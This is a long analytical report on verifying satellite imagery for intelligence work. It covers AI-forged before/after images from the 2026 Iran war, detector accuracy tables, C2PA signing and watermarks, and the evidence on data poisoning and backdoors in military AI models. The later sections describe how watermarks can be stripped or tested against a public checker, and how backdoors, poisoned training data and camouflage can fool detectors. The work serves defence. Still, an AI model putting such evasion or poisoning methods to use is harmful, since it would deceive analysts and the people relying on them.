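On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, the Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. *Fake Image Of Destroyed Early Warning AN/FPS-132 Radar In Qatar* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, relayed the claim in a post without a picture. The newspaper also posted two satellite images as proof, supposedly showing the radar before and after the attack.

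Accounts differ on which base the pair was said to show. AFP's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026) reported that the newspaper had claimed it was in Qatar, while the Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing The Economist, placed it in Bahrain. DW's fact-check *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) found that the caption was "An American radar in Qatar", but the images show the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "before" image matches a Google Earth picture dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles.

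The "after" image was an AI-altered copy of that picture. What appears to be the same pair was already on Facebook on 28 February, with no description. Schenk (2026) laid one image over the other in *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*. Some buildings had gained extra structures, which an explosion cannot explain. Months of construction could, but the same vehicles would not still be in exactly the same places.

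Other users posted the pair as Al Udeid air base in Qatar. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Summers (2026) ran that version through Google's detection tool. The tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output, and reported that Google AI had made all or part of the image.

Iran had in fact hit the base in Manama. Genuine satellite images showed damage there, even to the same white dome, but the details were different. An analyst who checked only whether Iran had attacked the base might have accepted the fake as proof and misjudged which buildings were still usable. DW counted more than 950,000 views of the newspaper's post, and AFP reported millions for the image as it spread in several languages.

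This forgery was easy to expose because the forger started from a picture that anyone could look up. A government with its own satellites could start from a recent unpublished image, and no public archive would contain a match.

### Google Earth's image generator

The Bahrain forger apparently took a picture from Google Earth and altered it with a separate Google AI tool. On 30 July 2026 Google combined the two. Horowitz (2026) announced in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* that anyone using Google Earth in a web browser could zoom in on a place, type a description and get a new picture of it. Horowitz, the product manager, suggested reconstructing Pompeii or planning a lakeside cabin. According to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, the feature used the current map view as its starting image, so it altered real scenes.

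Google had put a visible and an invisible watermark on each picture, and users could save it only inside a Google Earth project, with no direct download. Users got round the download restriction by taking screenshots.

Researchers and journalists quickly tested which requests the feature would block. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and got them all. NPR's own journalists generated an image of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil hub, on fire. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) describes how a reporter for 404 Media added a blast crater to an image of Los Angeles. The most relevant test for an intelligence agency is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google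 Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), where Matt Korda added a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one.

Google withdrew the feature on 31 July "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails". It also said that the generated pictures had never appeared in the main Google Earth view, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). An analyst who checked a suspect picture against that view was therefore still comparing it with real imagery.

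Critics disagreed about how much harm such a tool could do. One widely followed account on X called the damage to the credibility of satellite imagery catastrophic. Korda thought fake images alone were unlikely to start a war or influence targeting, and worried more about panic and confusion. Korda also wrote that researchers had quickly disproved Google's claim that people could identify the images by checking for the watermark. Withdrawing the feature made forgery less convenient but not much harder, since the Bahrain image was already five months old.

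### Checking the source and the archive

An analyst first needs to know which satellite took the picture and when. The operator can look for the image in its own records, and the analyst can use public orbital data to check whether the satellite could have seen the site at that time. A signed record from the operator would make this check much quicker.

A company's name on a picture is weak evidence that the picture is authentic. DW describes an X account that used the stolen logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai satellite intelligence company, to post a picture of burning oil tanks in Qatar. The real company publishes only on two Chinese platforms and had already warned about impostors. Several smoke plumes in the picture were at almost the same stage, which suggests that the forger had copied one plume. In another fake that AFP examined, the printed coordinates were gibberish.

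The next step is to find genuine images of the place and lay the suspect picture over them. Runways and buildings should line up, but cars, ships and shadows should usually differ, so a row of cars that exactly matches an old picture is a strong sign of copying.

The same comparison can support an image from a hostile source. During the war, Iran released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites used by the US and its partners. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Washington Post reporters compared them with the latest available images from the American company Planet Labs and with coarser ones from Copernicus, the European satellite programme. The reporters concluded that the Iranian images were probably genuine. Using them, they counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Older Planet images showed ten more damaged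 structures that the Iranian images had not covered.

### Testing shadows, scale and sensor

If the archive contains no match, the analyst can test whether the parts of the picture agree with one another. On flat ground seen from directly above,

shadow length = height ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

Shadows can help an analyst detect a composite image, because the sun should be at the same angle for every object in a scene. Suppose a water tower 20 metres high casts a shadow of 28 metres. The sun is then about 36 degrees above the horizon, and a bomber with a tail 12 metres high should cast a shadow of about 17 metres. A shadow of only 9 metres would require the sun to be at 53 degrees, so the bomber probably came from another picture. With half-metre pixels, an error of one pixel at each end of the shadow would change the measurement by only a metre, which is too little to explain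 the difference. The analyst can also calculate the sun's angle at the claimed date and time. If the shadows are consistent with each other but not with that angle, someone may have put a false date on a real image. Shadows are little help under cloud or when the forger has added only rubble.

Scale is another useful test. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) note that an object drawn by RSPaint tends to expand to fill the area marked for it. If each pixel covers half a metre, an aircraft with a 35-metre wingspan should be 70 pixels across. If it is 85 pixels across, its wingspan would be 42.5 metres, which is a reason to look more closely.

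The original file may contain further evidence, because many satellites also record near-infrared light, in which healthy plants look bright. The inpainting models in these experiments accept only ordinary three-colour pictures, so a forger who used one would also have to produce a believable infrared version. The analyst should ask for the full file and be cautious if the source refuses to supply anything better than a screenshot.

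### What forensic detectors catch

Forensic detectors are programs that learn to tell generated images from real ones. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) reports 95 percent accuracy on older GAN fakes, including the collection from Bo Zhao's study. But a detector may have learned only the faults of one collection. Five detectors that Arndt and colleagues trained on Zhao's collection were 98 to 100 percent accurate on other images from it, but averaged between 50 and 70 percent on three other collections, where guessing would score 50. Detectors trained on a much larger collection of a million images still scored only 47 to 72 percent on GDD.

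The table shows how detectors trained on GDD coped with new generators and with real images from new sources.

| Detector | Fakes caught, familiar generators | Fakes caught, new generators | False alarms, familiar sources | False alarms, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 1% | 18% |
| Co-Spy | 100% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 1% | 7% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 7% | 21% |
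| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 45% | 32% |

*Results on wholly generated scenes and real images, from Arndt and colleagues.*

The false alarms on new sources are a particular problem for an agency that buys images from several companies. They were worst on OrbitalNet, where AIDE wrongly flagged 30 percent of the real images and Co-Spy 82 percent. OrbitalNet's images came from the same four satellites as two of the training collections, so knowing the satellite is not enough to predict how a detector will behave. Cloud, low contrast and empty landscapes caused many of the errors. Increasing the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms on OrbitalNet from 100 to 81 out of 333, but raised those of DINOv3-sup from 40 to 44. An agency would have to test each detector on the images the agency buys. If fakes are rare, it should also expect most flags to be wrong, as with face morphs.

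Copies from social media are even harder to check, because compression removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. *SimLBR* (2026) reports that the accuracy of an older detector, LNP, fell from 84 percent to about 53 percent at all four levels of JPEG compression, while SimLBR's own accuracy hardly changed. The paper's main benchmarks were ordinary photographs, so the figures may not hold for satellite images. GDD has no separate test of compressed copies.

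Another kind of program marks the area it classifies as altered, which gives the analyst a specific place to check. Arndt and colleagues measured the accuracy of these markings with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect outline and falls when the software misses altered pixels or marks genuine ones. If a pasted aircraft covers 1,000 pixels and the software marks 1,000 pixels, 640 of them correctly, the score is 0.64. They tested one such program, TruFor, before and after training it on GDD.

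| What the forger did | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted an object from another image | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Pasted an object from the same image | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Pasted an inpainted piece into the original | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Kept the inpainting model's whole output | 0.35 | 0.75 |

*Accuracy in marking the altered area, from Arndt and colleagues.*

Objects from the same picture were the hardest to outline after training, probably because they had the same light, sharpness and sensor noise as their surroundings. The 0.89 for inpainted pieces is likely too high, because one model, RSPaint, made all the inpainted examples in both the training and the test images. When TruFor was trained on a different collection, it scored 0.95 on that collection and only 0.27 on GDD.

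### Photographing the place again

A second image from an independent operator is usually the strongest check. During an attack on Niamey airport in Niger, images circulated that supposedly showed the passenger terminal on fire. The satellite company Vantor told AFP that its imagery had helped confirm those images were fake.

Checking an image against a different type of sensor gives more assurance than checking it against a second camera. A radar satellite, for example, sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. A fake crater added to a colour photograph would not appear in the radar operator's archive. Radar may also help identify inflatable decoys, which would look the same in a second ordinary photograph. The investigative group Bellingcat used radar data from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellite to map war damage in Iran and the Gulf, according to CJR.

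The second sensor must be able to detect the feature. Sentinel-1's standard images show detail down to roughly 20 metres, enough to reveal a collapsed warehouse but not a broken antenna. Timing also matters. If one image shows four bombers on a runway and another shows the runway empty the next day, the bombers may have left. Craters, burned ground and destroyed buildings are better subjects for a second collection because they do not move.

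CJR reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for an image. At $300 each, an agency that bought a second image for each of 1,000 images a day would spend about $110 million a year. Buying one for only the ten most important images each day would cost about $1.1 million a year. Satellite time may be scarcer than money for an agency with its own satellites, because a satellite that turns to photograph one harbour again may miss another on the same pass. It makes sense to save second collections for images that could change a decision and that no other evidence supports.

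### When companies withhold images

Private companies supply much of the imagery that investigators use to check a suspect picture, and they can stop supplying it. Planet has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March 2026 it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and included all of Iran. It said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to attack allied forces and civilians. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold the images indefinitely at the US government's request, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

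SatNews (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored access. But in November, a New York Times report described new pressure from the Trump administration on satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). At the end of that month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that companies were withholding images of the Middle East war at Washington's request.

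Delaying the release of satellite images can protect troops, but it also makes fakes harder to expose. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that the case for an indefinite one was weak. Even two weeks is a long time for verification. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said independent images mattered most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people were still arguing over what had happened.

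The restrictions would probably affect a large agency with its own satellites less. Planet kept collecting images while it withheld them from customers. Smaller allied agencies are more exposed. In 2025, for example, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial imagery that the US government had bought. The restrictions can also make it harder for a well-equipped agency to refute a fake in public, because it may not want to reveal what its own satellites can see. Buying from companies in several countries reduces dependence on any one government, and some researchers turned to European, South American and Asian suppliers after Planet's cut-off.

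### Effects on analysts and on object detectors

There is much less evidence about how often false scenes fool analysts or object detectors than about how well forensic software catches them. Arndt and colleagues write that fake satellite images can now pass visual inspection, but they did not test human observers. Symeon Papadopoulos, a researcher in media verification, told DW that most people would probably not notice a small change in a satellite image. His opinion is about the general public, who rarely study such images, and gives no error rate for trained analysts.

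An analyst can ask who supplied a picture and whether bombers would plausibly be at the airfield it shows. But an analyst who already expects to see damage may look less carefully at a picture that shows it, and the Bahrain image was easier to believe because Iran really had attacked the base. Fakes can also make people doubt genuine evidence. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake.

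An object detector has no such expectations or doubts, and normally no information about where the picture came from. It might count a badly drawn aircraft that an analyst would reject, or miss a convincing one because the generated texture is slightly unusual. GDD's results do not show which error is more common, because its detectors looked for signs of forgery, not aircraft.

An agency could measure both effects with its own staff and software. It could mix a few hundred known composites with genuine images, ask analysts to report what they see, and run the same set through its object detector. It would need to keep the composites out of its real reports and training data. If some fakes fooled the detector but not the analysts, the agency would have a reason to have a person review similar detections. If some fooled both, it would have a reason to pay for a second collection.

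## Recording and verifying where an image came from

If an image file contained a signed record, software could check at once where a satellite picture came from, without anyone at the operator searching the archive. The main standard for such records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and the BBC. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada and Britain, advises suppliers of satellite imagery to consider using it.

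### One satellite image from operator to report

Content Credentials rely on the same hashes and signatures that can protect training data, but the record travels inside the image file and grows as people edit the picture. C2PA explains the process with a photograph from an ordinary camera. For a satellite picture of a submarine base, it would work like this:

1. The operator's software writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which satellite took it, when and where. It adds a thumbnail and a hash of the image, signs the list with the operator's private key and puts the signed record in the file. A separate time-stamping service can also sign the time, which stops the operator from backdating the record.

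2. The agency's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. A record that someone has copied from a different picture fails this test. The software also checks the signature and the operator's certificate, a file that links the key to its owner.

3. An analyst crops the picture to one pier and draws an arrow pointing to a submarine. The pixels have changed, so the operator's hash no longer matches. The editing program keeps the operator's record, adds an entry that lists the crop and the arrow, calculates a new hash and signs the entry with the agency's key.

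4. The press office shrinks the picture for a public report, and its software adds a third entry. A reader can load the published picture into a free checking website and see who signed it, when and with what tool.

The reader's software can compare only the newest hash with the picture. The operator's record is still in the file, but its hash was computed from the full-size original, which the reader does not have. So the reader has to trust the agency's statement that it only cropped the picture and added an arrow. If the operator later published the original, anyone could confirm that the agency had started from it. Some intermediate versions may also go unrecorded, because C2PA recommends a new entry only for significant events, such as creating a picture or exporting it from an editing program.

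C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the results a checker can give. "Valid" means nobody has altered the record or the picture since the last signature. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. If the checker finds no Content Credentials, either the file never had any or it has lost them.

According to NSA, an early version of the C2PA standard let people make their own certificates, which checkers would treat as trusted. C2PA fixed this by listing the organisations whose certificates count, and C2PA (2025) opened the list to any issuer that meets its requirements. These issuers give certificates to cameras and software, so "trusted" mostly describes the equipment, and a hostile intelligence officer can buy a trusted camera in a shop.

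### Recovering a lost record

A screenshot of the submarine picture is a new file without the record. Some social media sites also strip the record from uploaded pictures. C2PA therefore adds two other ways of finding the record.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny pixel changes that software can detect but people can't see. It holds very little data, but it can carry an identification number, which is enough to find the image's full record in a database. SynthID, the watermark that Google's tool found in the altered Bahrain picture, instead marks an image as AI-made.

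Fingerprinting does not change the picture. Software calculates a short code from the picture's broad features and searches an archive for similar codes. A simple version divides the picture into 64 squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three of the 64 digits, and an unrelated picture might differ in about half.

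This tolerance helps the agency find the original, but a match does not prove the copy is unaltered. The added fighter aircraft in the earlier example would cover less than 4 percent of one of the 64 squares, so the fingerprint would probably stay the same. Two genuine photographs of one harbour, taken a week apart, might also match. An analyst has to compare the two pictures by eye.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), lists 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce when a checker tries all three methods in turn. Only 20 give high confidence that the picture is exactly the one somebody signed. In 16 of those, the file still contains a record that matches the picture. In the other four, the attached record is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored record that does. A fingerprint alone never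 gives high confidence. The paper doesn't measure how often each combination occurs, so these counts don't mean that a third of real pictures would pass.

A screenshot would fail the high-confidence test even if its watermark survived, because the hash would no longer match. The watermark would still lead an analyst to the original, which may be almost as useful for intelligence work as passing the test. If the screenshot shows two submarines at the pier and the original shows one, the analyst has found the forgery without a forensic detector.

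### How well each method survives

| What happens to the picture | Signed record | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression or a new file format | Lost unless the software supports it | Usually survives | Usually still matches |
| Screenshot | Lost | Often survives | Usually still matches |
| Tight crop around one ship | Lost unless the software supports it | Depends on the watermark | Probably no match |
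| Deliberate removal | Easy | Possible for a skilled attacker | Possible with small, calculated changes |

*Expected results, based on the descriptions by C2PA and by Young and colleagues.*

The tight crop matters because these fingerprints match two pictures only when nearly all of both is similar. A satellite scene can cover a whole city, while a report may show only one ship from it. An agency could instead fingerprint many small, overlapping tiles of each scene, but it would need a much larger database and would probably get more false matches.

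Watermarks can survive some changes to a picture. NSA, for example, mentions experiments that recovered Content Credentials from printed copies. But watermarks are much less likely to survive when someone tries to remove them. Young and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 that show this. In *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues removed watermarks almost perfectly with very little damage to the pictures. In *Diffusion-Based Image Editing*, Fu, Carter and colleagues found that editing a picture with a diffusion model can break watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortion. The Bahrain forger might have escaped detection by Google's tool by running the picture through a second AI program.

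Publishing a watermark checker also helps attackers, who can change a fake slightly, test it and repeat until the checker finds no watermark. Keeping the checker private prevents this, but then outside fact-checkers can't use it either. Young and colleagues suggest using several watermarks or different keys before opening a checker to the public.

According to the report, advanced attackers such as states will probably be able to defeat even the best available signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. This is the report's most important finding for intelligence agencies, because their usual opponents are states. However, removing a record is much easier than forging one. An attacker who strips all three marks from a fake has an unsigned picture, and still needs access to somebody's signing key to make it look like a genuine picture from a satellite company.

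### What is in use and what is only proposed

Content Credentials are already used in ordinary photography. Young and colleagues list Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone among the devices that support them, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* adds a professional Sony video camera. Some AI image generators, including OpenAI's and Adobe's, also attach them. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025. According to C2PA, 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. The US Department of Defense displays Content Credentials on DVIDS, its public website for military photographs and video.

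Satellite imagery is much further behind. NSA's advice to imagery suppliers is voluntary, and its January 2025 survey of adoption covers cameras, editing programs, AI generators, social media and photo agencies but lists no satellite operators. Some operators may sign images for particular customers without announcing it.

NSA suggests that operators might in future add signing to systems already in service by updating their firmware. If an operator signed pictures only after they reached the ground, an intruder could alter them before they were signed.

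An agency can prepare before its suppliers start signing images. The NSA says the first step is to stop internal systems and contractors from changing or deleting image metadata, though it admits this may be hard for some organisations. Classified networks usually have no internet connection, so staff would also have to copy in the certificates needed to check signatures.

NGA has adopted a different kind of marking for intelligence that AI produces without human involvement. Breaking Defense reported that Whitworth, then NGA's director, said the agency put a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around every such product. According to ExecutiveGov, he said NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely, and that the president, the defence secretary and military commanders needed to understand it.

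The NGA label shows a commander that nobody has reviewed the product. It does not identify the images behind the product, so a count of aircraft could carry the same label whether it came from a signed satellite picture or a forged one. A border around a picture is also easy to crop off, so it would be useful to add a signed entry to the file. Engineers could also use that entry to keep unreviewed detections out of the next model's training data.

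### Whether provenance can replace detection

Forensic detectors do worse on images from unfamiliar generators, and NSA writes that detection "will always be a cat and mouse game". A better image generator does not make a signature easier to forge, however. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against a claim that a real image is fake. Such protection would be valuable to an agency that publishes evidence of, say, a missile deployment and expects the other government to deny it. Neither NSA nor Young and colleagues want to abandon detection, and an intelligence agency has several reasons to keep it.

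Most genuine pictures still have no record. C2PA advises people to treat a picture without one cautiously, while NSA writes that a missing record "should not automatically make media less trustworthy". Which advice is better depends on how many genuine pictures are signed. Suppose 1 in 100 of the pictures an agency receives is fake, and no fake has a trusted record. A missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

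1 ÷ share of genuine pictures without a record

If 5 percent of genuine pictures are signed, a missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by 1 ÷ 0.95, or 1.05, and the chance of a fake barely rises above 1 percent. If 95 percent are signed, it multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, and the chance rises to about 17 percent.

A missing signature is more suspicious when the image's supposed source signs a larger share of its images. If a satellite company signed everything it sold, an unsigned file that supposedly came straight from the company would be very suspicious, even if no other company signed anything. An unsigned copy of the same picture from social media would be less suspicious, because the site might have removed the signature.

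Like signed training data, an image with a valid signature can still be misleading. A trusted camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene, such as a harbour full of decoys, or of a screen showing a fake. A dishonest signer can also put false statements in the record.

Accurate records can mislead people too. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make one trivial edit to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI has modified the picture, and a crude checker then labels the whole picture as AI-made. A government could do this to a real satellite image of its own missile site and circulate the result to discredit the original. A good checker would show a thumbnail of the original and the edited area, so people could see that AI had changed only a patch of grass. Few people would look that closely, so the agency would do better to publish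 its own signed original.

Signing keys can also be stolen or misused. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, an attacker makes an AI picture, removes its marks, and uses a certificate stolen from someone's device to sign it as a camera photograph. An attacker may not have to steal the key, because on most personal computers the owner can alter the signing program or make another program use the key. Young and colleagues therefore put more trust in signing on well-guarded servers or in cameras with a protected chip. When someone discovers a theft, C2PA provides a way to withdraw trust from the certificate, and signed time stamps help separate genuine earlier pictures from later forgeries. But an isolated classified network would go on accepting the stolen key until someone updated its certificate lists.

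Many intelligence sources can't provide signed pictures. An informant may have an old phone, and a captured hard drive may hold pictures from a dozen unknown cameras. Signing can also endanger a secret source, because the record may include the camera's details and location, which could lead a hostile security service to the photographer. The standard allows people to remove some sensitive details, but the World Privacy Forum warns that products using the standard could override its privacy protections. Microsoft has released a prototype that signs pictures while hiding the signer's identity, which might help sources who have modern equipment and some training.

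An agency can add its own digital signature to an informant's picture when the picture arrives. The signature would reveal any later change to the picture but prove nothing about its history before then. The agency could keep the informant's name in a separate, restricted file.

Provenance can be useful without settling every case, which is the best reply to these objections. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 pictures a day, of which 10 are fake, and its forensic detector catches 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine pictures. Analysts would have to examine about 500 false alarms to find those 8 fakes. If 8,000 of the genuine pictures had trusted signatures from known satellite companies, the agency could run the detector on only the other 2,000 and still catch 8 fakes, with about 100 false alarms.

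The saving is large, but it comes mostly from pictures that were unlikely to be fake. Pictures from informants, hostile governments and social media would still need forensic work. A fake with a stolen signature would also skip the detector, so the agency should test some signed pictures. If it tested a random 5 percent of them, it would have a 4 percent chance of catching a single signed fake (0.05 × 0.8) and about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one of 50. Random tests could therefore reveal a long campaign but would probably miss a single forgery. A picture that could change an important decision needs a full examination whether or not it is signed.

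## Public evidence of poisoning and the dispute over using it as a weapon

No confirmed case of a poisoned intelligence or military AI system appears to be public. False images are better documented. Police have found face morphs in genuine passports, and a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state published a forged satellite picture during the 2026 war. Some security researchers still consider poisoning a major strategic threat, and a US Army lawyer has argued that the United States should use it against other countries' military AI.

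### The public record

Nearly all the strong evidence of poisoning comes from laboratories, where researchers poison models they trained themselves. Carlini and colleagues came close to a real attack when they bought expired domains that real datasets still pointed to, but they served nothing from those domains.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS, which separates exercises from incidents. PromptRiskDB's copies of the records list the expired-domain work as an exercise and a case from 2020 as an incident. In the 2020 case, according to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family and found that many near-identical samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. So many similar samples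 could distort any malware detector that trains on the platform's files.

The best-known incident involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Users coordinated to feed it racist language through its "repeat after me" command, and Tay began to use that language unprompted with other people (PromptRiskDB reproduces the record). This was a real attack on a released product, but anyone who talked to Tay could see the result. Tay also learned from conversations with the public, which detectors for satellite imagery don't normally do.

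The Pravda network is a more serious case. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found its articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Mark Ginsberg's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, in Breaking Defense, reports that a major model with downloadable weights reproduced such propaganda almost word for word when prompted. This is good evidence that propaganda has reached a model's weights. But a model can memorise a text without repeating its claims in ordinary answers, and the audit did not cover any agency's own tools.

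Governments have already suffered from attacks on AI other than poisoning. According to MITRE, an attack on one foreign tax authority's face recognition system caused losses of more than $77 million.

Some accounts make the public record of poisoning look longer than it is. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, under the heading "Data Poisoning Attacks are Real", cites a turtle that Google's software classified as a rifle and a Tesla that steered towards oncoming traffic. Both were evasion attacks, not poisoning. The security company Trend Micro describes a "real-world" poisoning case that came from its own research. It did find more than 8,000 exposed online stores of packaged software, 70 percent of which let outsiders change the contents, so attackers do have an opportunity. By then, ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Vectra AI, another security company, looked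 for a figure on how often poisoning happens and found none in any survey or analyst report it checked (*Data poisoning*).

### Why silence is weak evidence

An agency that discovered a poisoned model would have good reasons to keep quiet, because announcing it would reveal to the attacker what had worked and to everyone else which model the agency used. The attacker would keep quiet too. The agency might also never find out, since a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and when the model misses a ship there is no alert to investigate.

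Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker has poisoned at least one military system. If the public would hear about such an attack only one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) = 0.18, or 18 percent

If the public would hear about an attack eight times in ten, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for intelligence agencies, so the lack of reports should change few people's views. It also doesn't support the idea that many secret attacks have taken place.

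Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, believes, based on conversations with engineers, that real attackers have already struck commercial AI (CSET), but the examples given alongside his remark are stickers that fooled cars rather than poisoning. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation wrote in The Cipher Brief that attackers had exploited weaknesses in AI "in some cases", but named no poisoning case. Ginsberg, who considers poisoning the greater danger, writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered it in its own systems.

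### What each attack demands

A better guide to the risk is what an adversary would have to do and what else the same effort could achieve.

| Method | Access needed | Knowledge of the target | Time before any effect | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing poisoned pictures | None | Which sources the developers use | Months or years | Low for each picture |
| Mislabelling data | A labelling job or an intrusion | The labelling task | Months | Moderate if others relabel a sample |
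| Altering a model or its training program | An insider or a compromised supplier | Detailed | Weeks or months | Low in accuracy tests |
| A patch designed to fool a detector | None | Ideally a similar model | Days or weeks | High once a person looks |
| Camouflage or decoys | None | Little | Hours or days | Depends on quality |
| A false image | None | Little | Hours | High if others have real images |

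*Rough estimates for an attack on the detection of vehicles or ships.*

Poisoning a model through its data labellers may be easier than it sounds. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, cites a report that the Pentagon used gig-economy workers to label data for its drone programme. But a labeller can't choose which model the agency trains or when it goes into service. Poisoning wouldn't help an adversary who needs to hide a convoy next week unless the backdoor was already in place.

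In 2022 Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, studied evasion, not poisoning, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied, because other methods were often cheaper and more effective. Lohn was one of the researchers, so one can believe both that attacks happen and that the military risk is overstated.

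Their first experiment seems to contradict their conclusion, but it left out obstacles a real adversary would face. An attack made with full knowledge of a simple image classifier cut its accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent. An attack made without the training data or the model's design still cut it to 18 percent. In both cases, the researchers fed the altered pictures straight into the model. A real adversary would have to print or paint the pattern onto a vehicle, and radar or the vehicle's radio signals might still reveal it.

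Zhang and colleagues left out attackers who could change data inside American networks, partly because such intruders could do more destructive things. The same objection applies to many poisoning attacks. Someone who could alter NGA's training data could probably steal it, and might learn more by reading the agency's reports than by corrupting its ship detector. Poisoning would still have the advantage that a backdoor can keep working after security staff find and remove the intruder.

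Russia's recent methods have been much simpler. In June 2026 RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had painted trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones that strike up to 200 kilometres behind the front. They had earlier put tyres on aircraft wings and painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on empty concrete. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said that striped trucks no longer looked like the pictures the software was trained on. A person can easily see through the disguise. Nobody has published data on how often it works, and a Ukrainian spokesperson would not discuss specifics.

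Each pattern works only until the other side retrains its models. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* that if retraining takes six months, the adversary can replace the tyres with something else the next day. The advantage would be much smaller against tools that build a new model in hours or days, which NGA says some of its units have.

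IQT's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* reports that designed patches can fool detectors in overhead images but are easy to uncover. A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object that nobody would question, which is the main reason to make the extra effort of poisoning a detector. On present evidence, though, an agency should expect decoys, camouflage and false images far more often than a poisoned detector.

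### The case for treating poisoning as a strategic threat

The most detailed argument for taking the threat more seriously is *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), an April memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies that calls poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability". It starts from the fact that governments and armies rely on data and models they do not fully control. An attacker may therefore not need to break into a classified system, since leaving corrupted material where developers will collect it may be enough. Unlike propaganda, which has to persuade its reader, poisoned data can reach an analyst through a summary or search result without the analyst ever seeing the original.

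Hershkovitz adds that people and machines increasingly learn from the same sources. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's answer may check Wikipedia, where the chatbot may have got the error. The memorandum also warns that an attacker could plant a backdoor in peacetime and leave it dormant until a crisis, and that planting poison takes far fewer resources than finding and removing it.

The argument about shared sources is persuasive even if nobody has poisoned a military model. The memorandum's four main cases give weaker support to its statement that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". They are Tay, Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network, and a 2018 study that corrupted data used to calculate doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin. None involved an intelligence or military system, and two were research.

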